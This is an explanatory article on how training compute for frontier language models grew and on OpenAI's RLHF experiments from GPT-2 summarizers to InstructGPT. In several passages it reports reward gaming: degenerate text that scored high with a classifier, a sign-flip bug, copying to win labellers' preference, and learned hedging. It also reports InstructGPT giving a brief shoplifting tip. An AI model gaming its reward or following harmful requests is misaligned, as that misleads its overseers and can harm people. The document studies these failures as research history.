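| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3,640 | about 10,000 Nvidia V100s (est.) |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 (est.) | 6,800 (est.) | Google TPUs |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 29,000 | 6,144 Google TPU v4s |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | not disclosed | not disclosed | 2.6 × 10^24 (est.) | 30,000 (est.) | not disclosed |
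| GPT-4 (2023) | not disclosed | not disclosed | 2.1 × 10^25 (est.) | 240,000 (est.) | about 25,000 Nvidia A100s (est.) |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 440,000 | up to 16,000 Nvidia H100s |
| Grok 4 (2025) | not disclosed | not disclosed | 5 × 10^26 (est.) | 5.8 million (est.) | not disclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | not disclosed | not disclosed | nearly 10^27 (est.) | over 11 million (est.) | over 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs |

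The early estimates are uncertain. For GPT-1, Bhatia gives 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, but OpenAI's 2018 announcement gave 0.96 petaflop/s-days, which is over four times as much. The higher figure fits the published set-up better, since 100 passes through a billion tokens of books would take about 7 × 10^19 FLOP. Compute grew more than fifty million times between GPT-1 and GPT-6 Astra on Bhatia's figures, or about twelve million times if OpenAI's figure is used for GPT-1. The GPT-2 estimate may be too high, since it implies some 550 billion tokens, or nearly 60 passes through a 40-gigabyte training set.

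The compute totals for Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra include reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, because by 2025 reinforcement learning accounted for a noticeable part of the largest runs.

GPT-6 Astra is the largest training run with a public compute estimate. A research summary by Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest, with half the compute, but the summary may predate an estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The hardware makes Bhatia's figure plausible. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as calling GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. A Blackwell GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision. If 100,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed, they would reach 10^27 FLOP in just under four months.

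### More chips, longer runs, better chips and more money

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. This trend is based on the five largest models at each date, and individual companies can depart from it. OpenAI's compute grew about 3,200-fold in the little over six years from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra. That is less than fourfold a year, partly because GPT-3 was already far above the trend when it appeared.

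The compute used to train a model is the product of the number of chips, how long they run and how many operations each performs per second. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) puts GPT-3's training run at 14.8 days on 10,000 V100 chips, each averaging 25 trillion operations per second. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses estimates of 90 to 100 days for GPT-4's run. If GPT-4 was trained on 25,000 A100 chips, as is widely reported, each averaged about 100 trillion operations per second. Compute rose 67-fold between the two models. On these figures, more chips contributed a factor of 2.5, faster chips a factor of about 4 and the longer run a factor of 6.4.

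Longer training runs can't add much more to the growth in compute. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier models had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and attributed about a third of all scaling since 2018 to it. But chips and algorithms improve every year, so a laboratory that starts a very long run finishes behind one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimated that runs stop being worthwhile beyond about nine months, and expected frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with a likely range of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from a factor of 5 a year to about 3.6 unless developers added chips faster.

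The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest site in December 2025 could have completed more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. The largest in late 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022.

Compute equals dollars spent times operations per dollar, so the same growth can also be divided between those two factors. The cost of training frontier models has risen by a factor of 3.5 a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance every year. Together, these rates imply that compute grows by a factor of 5.2 a year, close to the measured trend. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth therefore came from larger budgets and a quarter from cheaper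 computing. Over the whole 10,000-fold rise, budgets grew about a thousandfold, and the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew by a factor of five to ten.

Better hardware still made a large difference to everyone behind the frontier. Rough estimates from 2022 put the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run at $12 million and that of OPT-175B, Meta's copy of it two years later, at $1.7 million. OPT-175B cost less mainly because it was trained on the newer A100 chip. A laboratory could wait two years and train a model like GPT-3 for about a seventh of the price, but it couldn't reach the frontier that way. The first GPT-3-sized models appeared when they did mainly because somebody chose to pay for the compute.

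More compute in the final run has not always meant a better model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop between these two 2025 models to OpenAI's shift toward post-training, which the company could not yet scale up productively in the time it had. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, much of it for experiments that never appear in a table of training runs. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, pointed out that Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller rivals, though it was pre-trained on more data than any other model at the time. Some people cited in the article suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' better algorithms.

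The largest known training run also only about doubled in size between Grok 4, in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra. That is well below the trend, but many developers keep their figures private, so a larger run could easily have gone unreported.

### Was RLHF the reason for scaling?

One account of why people paid for larger models is that they wanted to apply RLHF to them. In *Building Anthropic*, a video that Anthropic posted in December 2024, its seven co-founders talk about their years at OpenAI, where several of them had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, calls RLHF on top of language models "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the models of the time "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of".

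This is a recollection from more than four years after GPT-3, by someone with a reason to remember scaling as safety work. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-minded company and also trains some of the largest models in the world, which is easier to reconcile if safety research required large models.

Earlier evidence supports part of it, however. Amodei co-authored the 2017 paper on the experiments with Atari games and simulated robots. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that he told her in a 2019 interview that his team wanted a language model "that humans can give feedback on and interact with", strong enough for a real conversation about human values. GPT-1 had been too limited for that. Also in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues, including Amodei, wrote that learning rewards for language was a key to making reinforcement learning practical and safe in the real world.

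Others in OpenAI's safety group ran into the same limitation. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) wanted to study a method in which two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. They proposed using people in place of the AI systems because machine learning was still too primitive for most interesting debates. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate this, and were writing before anyone had trained GPT-3.

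So the motive was real in 2019, but "the whole reason" is too strong. In the same conversation, another co-founder adds that the scaling work belonged to the safety team partly because forecasting AI trends would get the group, and safety itself, taken seriously. Amodei replies, "Correct." Work published at the time is also consistent with this reason. *AI and Compute*, published by Amodei and Danny Hernandez in 2018, showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. A third reason mentioned in the video is that language models would learn people's unstated knowledge, at a time when many researchers feared that powerful AI might not understand human values at all.

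The papers on the models give different reasons. GPT-2 was an attempt to do without labelled datasets. Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3 as a way to avoid collecting thousands of examples for each new task, and left learning from humans to future work. Amodei was also one of several people in charge. Alec Radford had started the GPT line, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted to see how far scaling would go. Hao also describes competitive and financial motives: Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible to stay ahead but withhold the result, and an enlarged GPT-2 helped to win over Bill Gates before Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

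Critics, some of them in the AI safety community, think the safety motive did harm by speeding up the whole field. They say that no other company was ready to train transformers on text at this scale, and that OpenAI's safety researchers pushed for it, published the scaling laws that showed rivals how to follow, and then developed the technique that made the models pleasant enough to sell. Hao's reporting gives this some support. After OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020, DeepMind moved more resources into language models, while Google's leaders held out until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. One critic guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because of OpenAI.

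OpenAI's researchers expected others to build such models anyway. DeepMind finished training Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3, within about seven months of the GPT-3 paper, so it must have already done some of the groundwork when the paper came out. But this is weaker evidence for the researchers' view than it seems, because Geoffrey Irving had been arguing for larger language models at DeepMind since late 2019, in a memo he brought from OpenAI.

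Training compute is a cruder check. In October 2019, seven months before GPT-3, Google released T5, an 11-billion-parameter transformer that took about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train. GPT-3 used nearly ten times as much. At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 months, so GPT-3 came perhaps ten months early. That would be a modest acceleration, but the calculation assumes the trend would have been as steep without GPT-3, which the critics dispute.

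## 2019 and 2020: the first preference training of GPT models

OpenAI first applied RLHF to its GPT models in two studies a year apart. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, built like GPT-3. The two teams overlapped, and each used about 60,000 human comparisons to train its models to summarize Reddit posts. The 2019 model mostly copied sentences from the posts. The 2020 models condensed and rephrased them, and carefully trained labellers preferred their summaries to those written by the people who wrote the posts. The larger models are an obvious explanation for the improvement, but the researchers had also changed how they worked with labellers.

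### Teaching GPT-2 a style

In the 2019 study, both of the networks that RLHF trains started as copies of the pre-trained GPT-2 model. One copy became the policy, and the other, with a new, randomly initialized output layer, became the reward model.

Two of the four tasks were about style. The policy read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more. Labellers hired through Scale AI saw four continuations at a time. In one task they picked the most "positive and happy" continuation, and in the other the most vividly descriptive. Showing four at once let them judge more continuations for each excerpt they read. The reward model extended the Bradley-Terry formula to four options, so the probability of choosing an option was e^r, where r is that option's reward, divided by the sum of e^r over all four. PPO then trained the policy on 2 million continuations, or about 48 million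 tokens.

Labellers preferred continuations from a policy trained with 5,000 human choices to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Policies trained with 20,000 choices did no better. Continuing to collect labels while the policy learned didn't help either, although it had been essential on Pong. The training worked even though two labellers judging sentiment picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% if they had picked at random.

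Christiano and colleagues had used about the same number of comparisons, 5,500, for each Atari game. Judging the mood of a paragraph seems much harder than judging play in Pong, but GPT-2 had already learned to recognize such features of text during pretraining, so the labels only had to indicate which features people wanted.

The team also tried replacing human labels with a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be a positive review. The classifier was trained on Amazon reviews, and positive reviews don't read much like happy scenes in a novel. Labellers preferred the policy trained on human choices to the one trained on the classifier 77% of the time.

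### What the KL penalty preserved

When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy on the review classifier without a KL penalty, it wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated these as 99.97% likely to be positive. When the researchers replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewarded varied output, the policy still wrote gibberish.

A bug showed that the KL penalty kept the text fluent while the reward alone determined its content. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, and also reversed the sign of the KL penalty in a way that still tied the policy to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy, now rewarded for low ratings, learned to write nothing else, whatever the excerpt was about. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when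 it had finished.

The best possible policy under the penalty has a simple formula. With π₀ for the starting model, r for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty, it is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this for r and substitute the result into the objective given earlier, the average of r − β log(π / π₀). The objective becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The policy can't affect the first term, and the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

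The best policy under RLHF with a KL penalty is therefore a reweighted version of the starting model. Suppose two summaries are equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 0.1, the value used for news articles, the best policy would write the higher-reward one e^10, or about 22,000, times as often as the other. With β = 1, it would write it only 2.7 times as often. A text with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, however high its reward.

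PPO only approximates this optimum. The team estimated the optimum for a smaller GPT-2 by sampling many continuations and reweighting them with the formula. After training on 2 million continuations, the policy's reward was still well below the best possible at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### Why text cannot be learned from random weights

A network with random parameters gives every string of tokens roughly the same probability. If training started from such a network, π₀ would have almost no effect in the formula, leaving only the reward to separate English from noise. The gibberish that scored 99.97% suggests that the reward couldn't do this alone.

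A rough calculation, which is in neither paper, shows the size of the gap. Picking one token out of 50,257 takes ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats, so specifying one 24-token text takes about 260. If the base model's average loss on such text is 3 nats a token, specifying the text using the model takes only 72 nats, so pre-training has supplied about 188. During reinforcement learning, the team adjusted β to keep the sentiment policy about 10 nats from its starting model. That is 0.4 nats a token, so a typical token in the trained policy's output was about 1.5 times as likely as before. By this measure, pre-training did nearly 20 times as much as reinforcement learning to narrow down the text. The 3 nats are an assumption, but pre-training accounts for most of the narrowing at any plausible value.

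The labels couldn't have filled the gap either. A choice among four options carries at most ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, of information, so 5,000 choices carry at most about 6,900 nats. At 3 nats per token, about 1,600 words of ordinary text carry the same amount.

Another way to picture 10 nats is best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n outputs from a model, scores them with the reward model and keeps the best. Stiennon and colleagues used it as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning, since it needs no further training of the policy. They calculated how far it moves from the original model as

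KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n

This gives 1.2 nats for n = 8 and 5.2 nats for n = 512. Reaching 10 nats requires an n of about 60,000. The sentiment policy therefore moved about as far from GPT-2 as a program that generates 60,000 continuations and keeps only one. Moving 188 nats from a random network in the same way would take about 10^82 samples.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if a model has only two possible outputs, each with a probability of one half, the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same output rarely comes up twice in the n samples, which should usually hold for 24-token passages of prose. Policies at the same distance from the starting model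 can still differ in quality. In the 2020 experiments, PPO moved further from the starting model than best-of-n did to reach the same reward, so the sentiment policy's continuations were probably less positive than the best of 60,000.

Later theory supports the main point. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, proved that best-of-n sampling succeeds if and only if the base model gives enough probability to good responses, a property they call coverage. Next-token training tends to produce coverage, but the pre-training loss predicts it imperfectly. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while the model's fit to its training distribution was still improving. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a related worst-case result. Unless an algorithm queries the reward of at least an eighth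 of all possible responses, the computation it needs grows as the base model's coverage gets worse, up to limits that depend on β and the number of parameters.

According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that starts with coverage can lose it during training and become exponentially slow, even with a KL penalty.

The best objection to the random-weights argument is that a policy that gets partial credit can improve in small steps, as the Atari policies did from a random start. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) by training models to produce a particular line from a film. When only the exact line earned a reward, the result depended on how often the model produced it before training. One model went from producing it 3.5% of the time to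 99.9%, and another went from 0.5% to 10%. A third, which never produced the line in 10,000 attempts, never learned it. Rewarding near misses raised the second model to almost 50%. On a competition maths problem, a model that started at 4% correct reached 92% with credit for intermediate steps, but only 10% when just the final answer counted.

They conclude from this that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. Their results support this for rare behaviour, but less so for absent behaviour. After they had trained the maths model until it never gave the correct answer, rewarding intermediate steps improved its working, but it still never got the answer right.

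A reward model trained on human comparisons gives partial credit, since it scores every text. But its scores are meaningful only for the kind of text that people compared, which in 2019 was GPT-2's fluent English. A language model that produced random tokens couldn't have learned to write a sentence from those scores, and having people compare random strings couldn't have made this possible.

Reinforcement learning may need surprisingly little pre-training to work. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, saved copies of a 1-billion-parameter model as it trained and applied reinforcement learning to each, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. After 4 billion tokens of pre-training, reinforcement learning could raise the model's score on grade-school problems from about 2% to 18%, although some runs failed to improve until the model had seen 10 billion.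 By the 6 × N × D rule, pre-training on 4 billion tokens took about 0.3 petaflop/s-days, less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-1.

This weakens any claim that reinforcement learning on text needed enormous models. However, a fifth of the training text was high-quality maths, and a model that gets 18% of such problems right isn't much use. Extra maths text in pre-training also increased the gain from reinforcement learning more than a fourfold increase in parameters did. A base model needs training text relevant to the task, and a large general model like GPT-2 or GPT-3 has been trained on some text about almost everything people write about.

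### The summarizer that copied

GPT-2's pretraining had prepared it to write happy prose, but summarizing was harder. Ziegler and colleagues gave the model up to 500 tokens of a Reddit post or news article and had it write a summary of up to 75 tokens. During training, they collected 60,000 human choices among summaries for each dataset and refitted the reward model 19 times.

Labellers preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. But the researchers found that the policy was copying whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers liked the first three sentences of the source text even better, preferring them to the policy's summaries by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

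The model learned to copy partly because copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions penalized false statements but didn't discourage copying. When GPT-2 copied a sentence, the result was usually true, so labellers chose it and training reinforced copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset. The copying model made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, while GPT-2 without preference training did so in 6 of 30 on each.

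This doesn't explain why copied text also beat summaries written by people. The team suspected that labellers favoured copied text because they could check it against the source at a glance, whereas checking a paraphrase meant reading the whole text. Labels had to come back quickly to keep the training run going, which made poor labelling hard to catch. On Reddit summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers only 38% of the time, compared with 61% agreement between two researchers.

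The human summaries were also a weak standard. Reddit users had written theirs for fun as much as for information, and one long post about a singer ended with the summary "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Labellers were also sometimes right to prefer a news article's first three sentences to its reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues later looked at 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred those sentences. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article, probably because news sites write these highlights for readers who have already seen the headline.

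The copying was also somewhat selective. The policy opened with the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time, but almost never when the post began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". The labels may have had little to do with this, because GPT-2 already skipped greetings before any preference training.

Another version of the policy started from a model fine-tuned on human summaries. It copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, but only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate. It often swapped names or merged sentences that didn't belong together. On Reddit, labellers preferred the copying model to this one by 80% to 20%. Copying was probably the better strategy for a model that paraphrased this badly, so training on the labels may have moved GPT-2 towards the best summaries it could produce.

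### The second attempt, with larger models

Stiennon and colleagues focused on Reddit posts because a careful reader would judge a post's opening sentences to be a poor summary of it. They first fine-tuned their models on human summaries of 24 to 48 tokens from about 123,000 posts. Both the reward model and the policy started from the fine-tuned model. They used a separate network for the value function because sharing one with the policy had given worse results.

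They also collected labels in large batches instead of during training. After each batch of pairs, they trained new models on all the labels so far and used those models to produce some of the next batch. Ziegler and colleagues had recommended this after collecting labels during training and finding that a bug in any part of the system stopped all of it. The slower pace also left time to supervise labellers. The team paid them by the hour, not by the pair, gave them paid training and dismissed those who did worst. Labellers could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Before seeing a post, they wrote down what each summary seemed to say, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post.

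The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons and took thousands of hours of labelling. On a test set, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

Preference training clearly improved on supervised training. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 70% of the time, or about 65% after an adjustment for their greater length. These figures are lower than the 96% from 2019 but more informative, because the labellers now judged much as the researchers did and the team had removed many of the poorest references.

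The larger policy hadn't learned to copy either. By one measure, based on word pairs shared with the post, it copied slightly less than the supervised model of the same size.

The model's summarization skill also carried over to news articles, which it had not been trained on. On a seven-point scale, its summaries averaged 5.25, against 4.41 for the Reddit-trained supervised model, 5.40 for a supervised model trained on news and 5.54 for the human references. Its summaries were also little more than half as long as those of the news-trained model, which probably lowered their coverage scores. The first three sentences of the article, used as a summary, scored higher than all of these, at 6.23.

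The reward models responded to a summary's meaning as well as its wording. When the team swapped people's roles in a summary, so that it said the wrong person did something, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. Its weaknesses included a bias towards long summaries, and training a policy too far towards a higher score made the policy's summaries worse.

Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days for 1 million summaries. If those GPUs ran as fast as the ones that trained GPT-3, that is about 8 petaflop/s-days, at least 800 times the compute of an Atari run in 2017. Pre-training a model of this size on 300 billion tokens takes about 140 petaflop/s-days, so the reinforcement learning added around 6% to that.

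### Size or better labelling?

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 774 million | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point for the main policy | Base model | Model fine-tuned on human summaries |
| Human judgements on Reddit posts | 60,000, best of four | 64,832, better of two |
| Collection | Continuous, during training | In batches |
| Labellers' agreement with researchers | 38% (chance: 25%) | 77% (chance: 50%) |
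| Outputs generated in reinforcement learning | 2 million | 1 million |

The number of labels hardly changed, so it can't explain the improvement, but their quality improved a great deal. The two agreement rates aren't directly comparable, because chance gives 25% with four options and 50% with two. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, labellers' agreement with researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54. The researchers' agreement with one another was almost the same in both years, at 0.48 and 0.46, which suggests that the task had not become much easier.

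The smaller of the two 2020 models is the best evidence that size wasn't the main reason the copying stopped, because it had only 1.7 times as many parameters as the 2019 model. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, so an increase of 1.7 times would add less than 1.5 points. Starting from human summaries had also nearly eliminated copying on Reddit in 2019, with the old labels and model, but it hadn't made the paraphrases accurate or led labellers to prefer them. Better labels dealt with the preference problem, and a stronger base model probably helped with accuracy. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was stronger than its size suggests because it had trained on 200 to 300 billion tokens from a broader mix of sources.

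Collecting labels in batches made careful labelling possible, but batching in itself doesn't seem to have helped the models learn. On Reddit data in 2019, labellers had preferred the policy trained on labels collected continuously to one trained only on labels collected beforehand, by 64% to 36%.

Model size mattered more once the labels were good. With the same comparisons, increasing the model from 1.3 billion to 6.7 billion parameters raised the win rate against human references from 61% to about 70%. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) also found that gains grew with size when they rebuilt the whole procedure with openly available models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The two larger models beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released, although GPT-3.5, rather than people, judged the results.

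Larger models also reduced the number of labels needed. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 points. At these rates, moving from 1.3 billion to 6.7 billion parameters added about 4.3 points, and getting the same improvement from labels alone would have taken about 15 times as many, or nearly a million comparisons. This estimate extends the trend well beyond the 64,000 comparisons the team tested, so the exact figure is uncertain. But a million careful comparisons would have taken tens of thousands of hours of work for a single task, whereas a laboratory could reuse a larger pre-trained model for every task.

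Neither study trained the 2019 model on the 2020 labels, which would have separated the causes cleanly. OpenAI also did not test whether labellers would have achieved as much by spending those thousands of hours writing good summaries for supervised training, because it judged that too expensive.

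## 2022: InstructGPT and what its training cost

OpenAI trained its 2020 policies only to summarize Reddit posts. InstructGPT had to respond to whatever GPT-3's users typed, from requests for rap lyrics about a news story to questions about a piece of Java code. Ouyang and colleagues kept the 2020 procedure almost unchanged and applied it to versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI released the models in January 2022 and the paper in March. The largest policy was 26 times the size of the largest summarizer, yet training it took less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-3. Most of that compute went to further training on GPT-3's original training text.

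### Forty labellers and three sets of prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. Users' prompts sometimes raised sensitive subjects, so candidates took a test first. The researchers mostly chose people who wrote good answers to prompts on such subjects and who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, both about which answers were better and about which texts might cause offence. Of the 19 labellers who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

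The team assembled a separate set of training prompts for each stage:

| Stage | Prompts | From labellers | From users | What labellers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | Wrote an answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | Ranked 4 to 9 model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first set contains fewer than 12,725 distinct tasks, because labellers often wrote one instruction with several worked examples and the team made several training prompts from it. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens on labellers' prompts and 88 on users'. All the written answers, including those the team held back for validation, came to about 620,000 tokens, and GPT-3 had already trained on nearly 500,000 times as many.

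One prompt gave a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list. The labeller's answer named nine ingredients. GPT-3 responded with the next step of the recipe, baking the dish uncovered for 20 to 25 minutes. InstructGPT wrote a shopping list but put the baking step at the top and made up most of the quantities.

The rankings produced far more data than the written answers. Each ranking contained 6 to 36 pairs, so before dropping ties, the team had between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs for training the reward model. The summarization project had about 65,000.

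### A reward model of 6 billion parameters

All three policies trained against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. The team also tried 175-billion-parameter reward models, which sometimes predicted held-out comparisons better but were less stable to train. This instability was a serious drawback because the value function starts as a copy of the reward model.

The other reason for keeping the reward model and value function small was to save compute and memory. By the per-token figures given earlier, reinforcement learning on a 175-billion-parameter policy takes about 18 × 10^11 FLOP per token when those two networks are small. If both were as large as the policy, it would take 31.5 × 10^11, about 75% more, and the hardware would have to hold four networks of GPT-3's size instead of two. In preliminary experiments, policies trained with the small reward model were just as good.

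The team tested whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of particular people by dividing the labellers into five groups and training models on data from four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labellers in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other at about the same rate.

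Mostly for historical reasons, the team started the final reward model from a version of GPT-3 that it had fine-tuned on public question-answering datasets. Starting from the base model or the supervised model gave similar results. The details of any later fine-tuning apparently mattered little as long as the starting model had been pre-trained.

### The reinforcement learning run

The policy started as GPT-3 after two passes of training on the written answers. It then trained on 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one answer, so it answered each prompt about eight times. PPO updated the policy after every 512 episodes, or 500 times in total.

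The KL penalty again needed tuning. The team settled on β = 0.02, and labellers rated the answers poorly when β was 0 or 2.

The team found no benefit from training the 1.3-billion-parameter policy with PPO for more than 256,000 episodes, though it left open whether more prompts or a larger policy would change this. So at least for the small model, the compute available for reinforcement learning did not limit the result.

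### How InstructGPT compared with GPT-3

Labellers compared the models' answers to prompts from users whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. The comparison favours InstructGPT because GPT-3 is only a base model, so two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would improve GPT-3's answers when placed before the user's prompt. Even when GPT-3 was given the winning text, labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

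InstructGPT also beat a stronger baseline, GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning on the written answers alone, about 73% of the time. This suggests that the comparisons and reinforcement learning added a lot to what the model had learned from those answers.

Labellers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, an awkward result for anyone who explains a model's usefulness by its compute alone.

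Two checks make the preference results more convincing. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had produced some. The test prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, who may have phrased their requests to suit those models, so the team repeated the test with prompts that users had sent to GPT-3 and got similar results.

InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time, compared with 41%) on tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

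InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the two were about equal, and when told to be biased and offensive, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It had learned to follow harmful instructions too. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested switching bar codes and befriending an employee. This was partly because the team had labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training. The order changed only in the final evaluations.

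Other faults probably came from the labels too. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories and noted that none had firm scientific support. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this. The researchers had told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, told Fortune (2022) that the model would still sometimes ignore an instruction or produce something toxic. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reported that some customers also found it much less creative than the base models, a loss the public benchmarks had not revealed.

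### Abilities that the labels did not teach

At least 96% of the training prompts were in English, and very few involved code. Yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about programs. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Given a request in Swedish, InstructGPT followed the instruction but answered almost entirely in English. The team chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred.

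The model must have learned French in pre-training, since the labellers taught it almost none. It learned from the labels to treat a prompt as a request, and this carried over to languages and subjects that the labels barely covered.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the models, describes the whole procedure as a way of "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had. It argues that the training had limited capacity to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. This supports the claim but doesn't prove it, because a small amount of well-chosen data can sometimes teach a model a lot. The French story is better evidence, because GPT-3 could clearly write French and lacked only the tendency to do what the prompt asked.

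### Losses on benchmarks and how the team repaired them

Preference training also made GPT-3 worse at some things it had done well, a loss known as the alignment tax. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four public benchmarks, with worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension and score each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shares with the correct one. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage.

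| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the effect of the team's remedy, which was to continue pre-training during reinforcement learning. For every episode, the training program also drew eight texts at random from GPT-3's original data and trained the policy to predict their tokens. With the notation used earlier, the objective became

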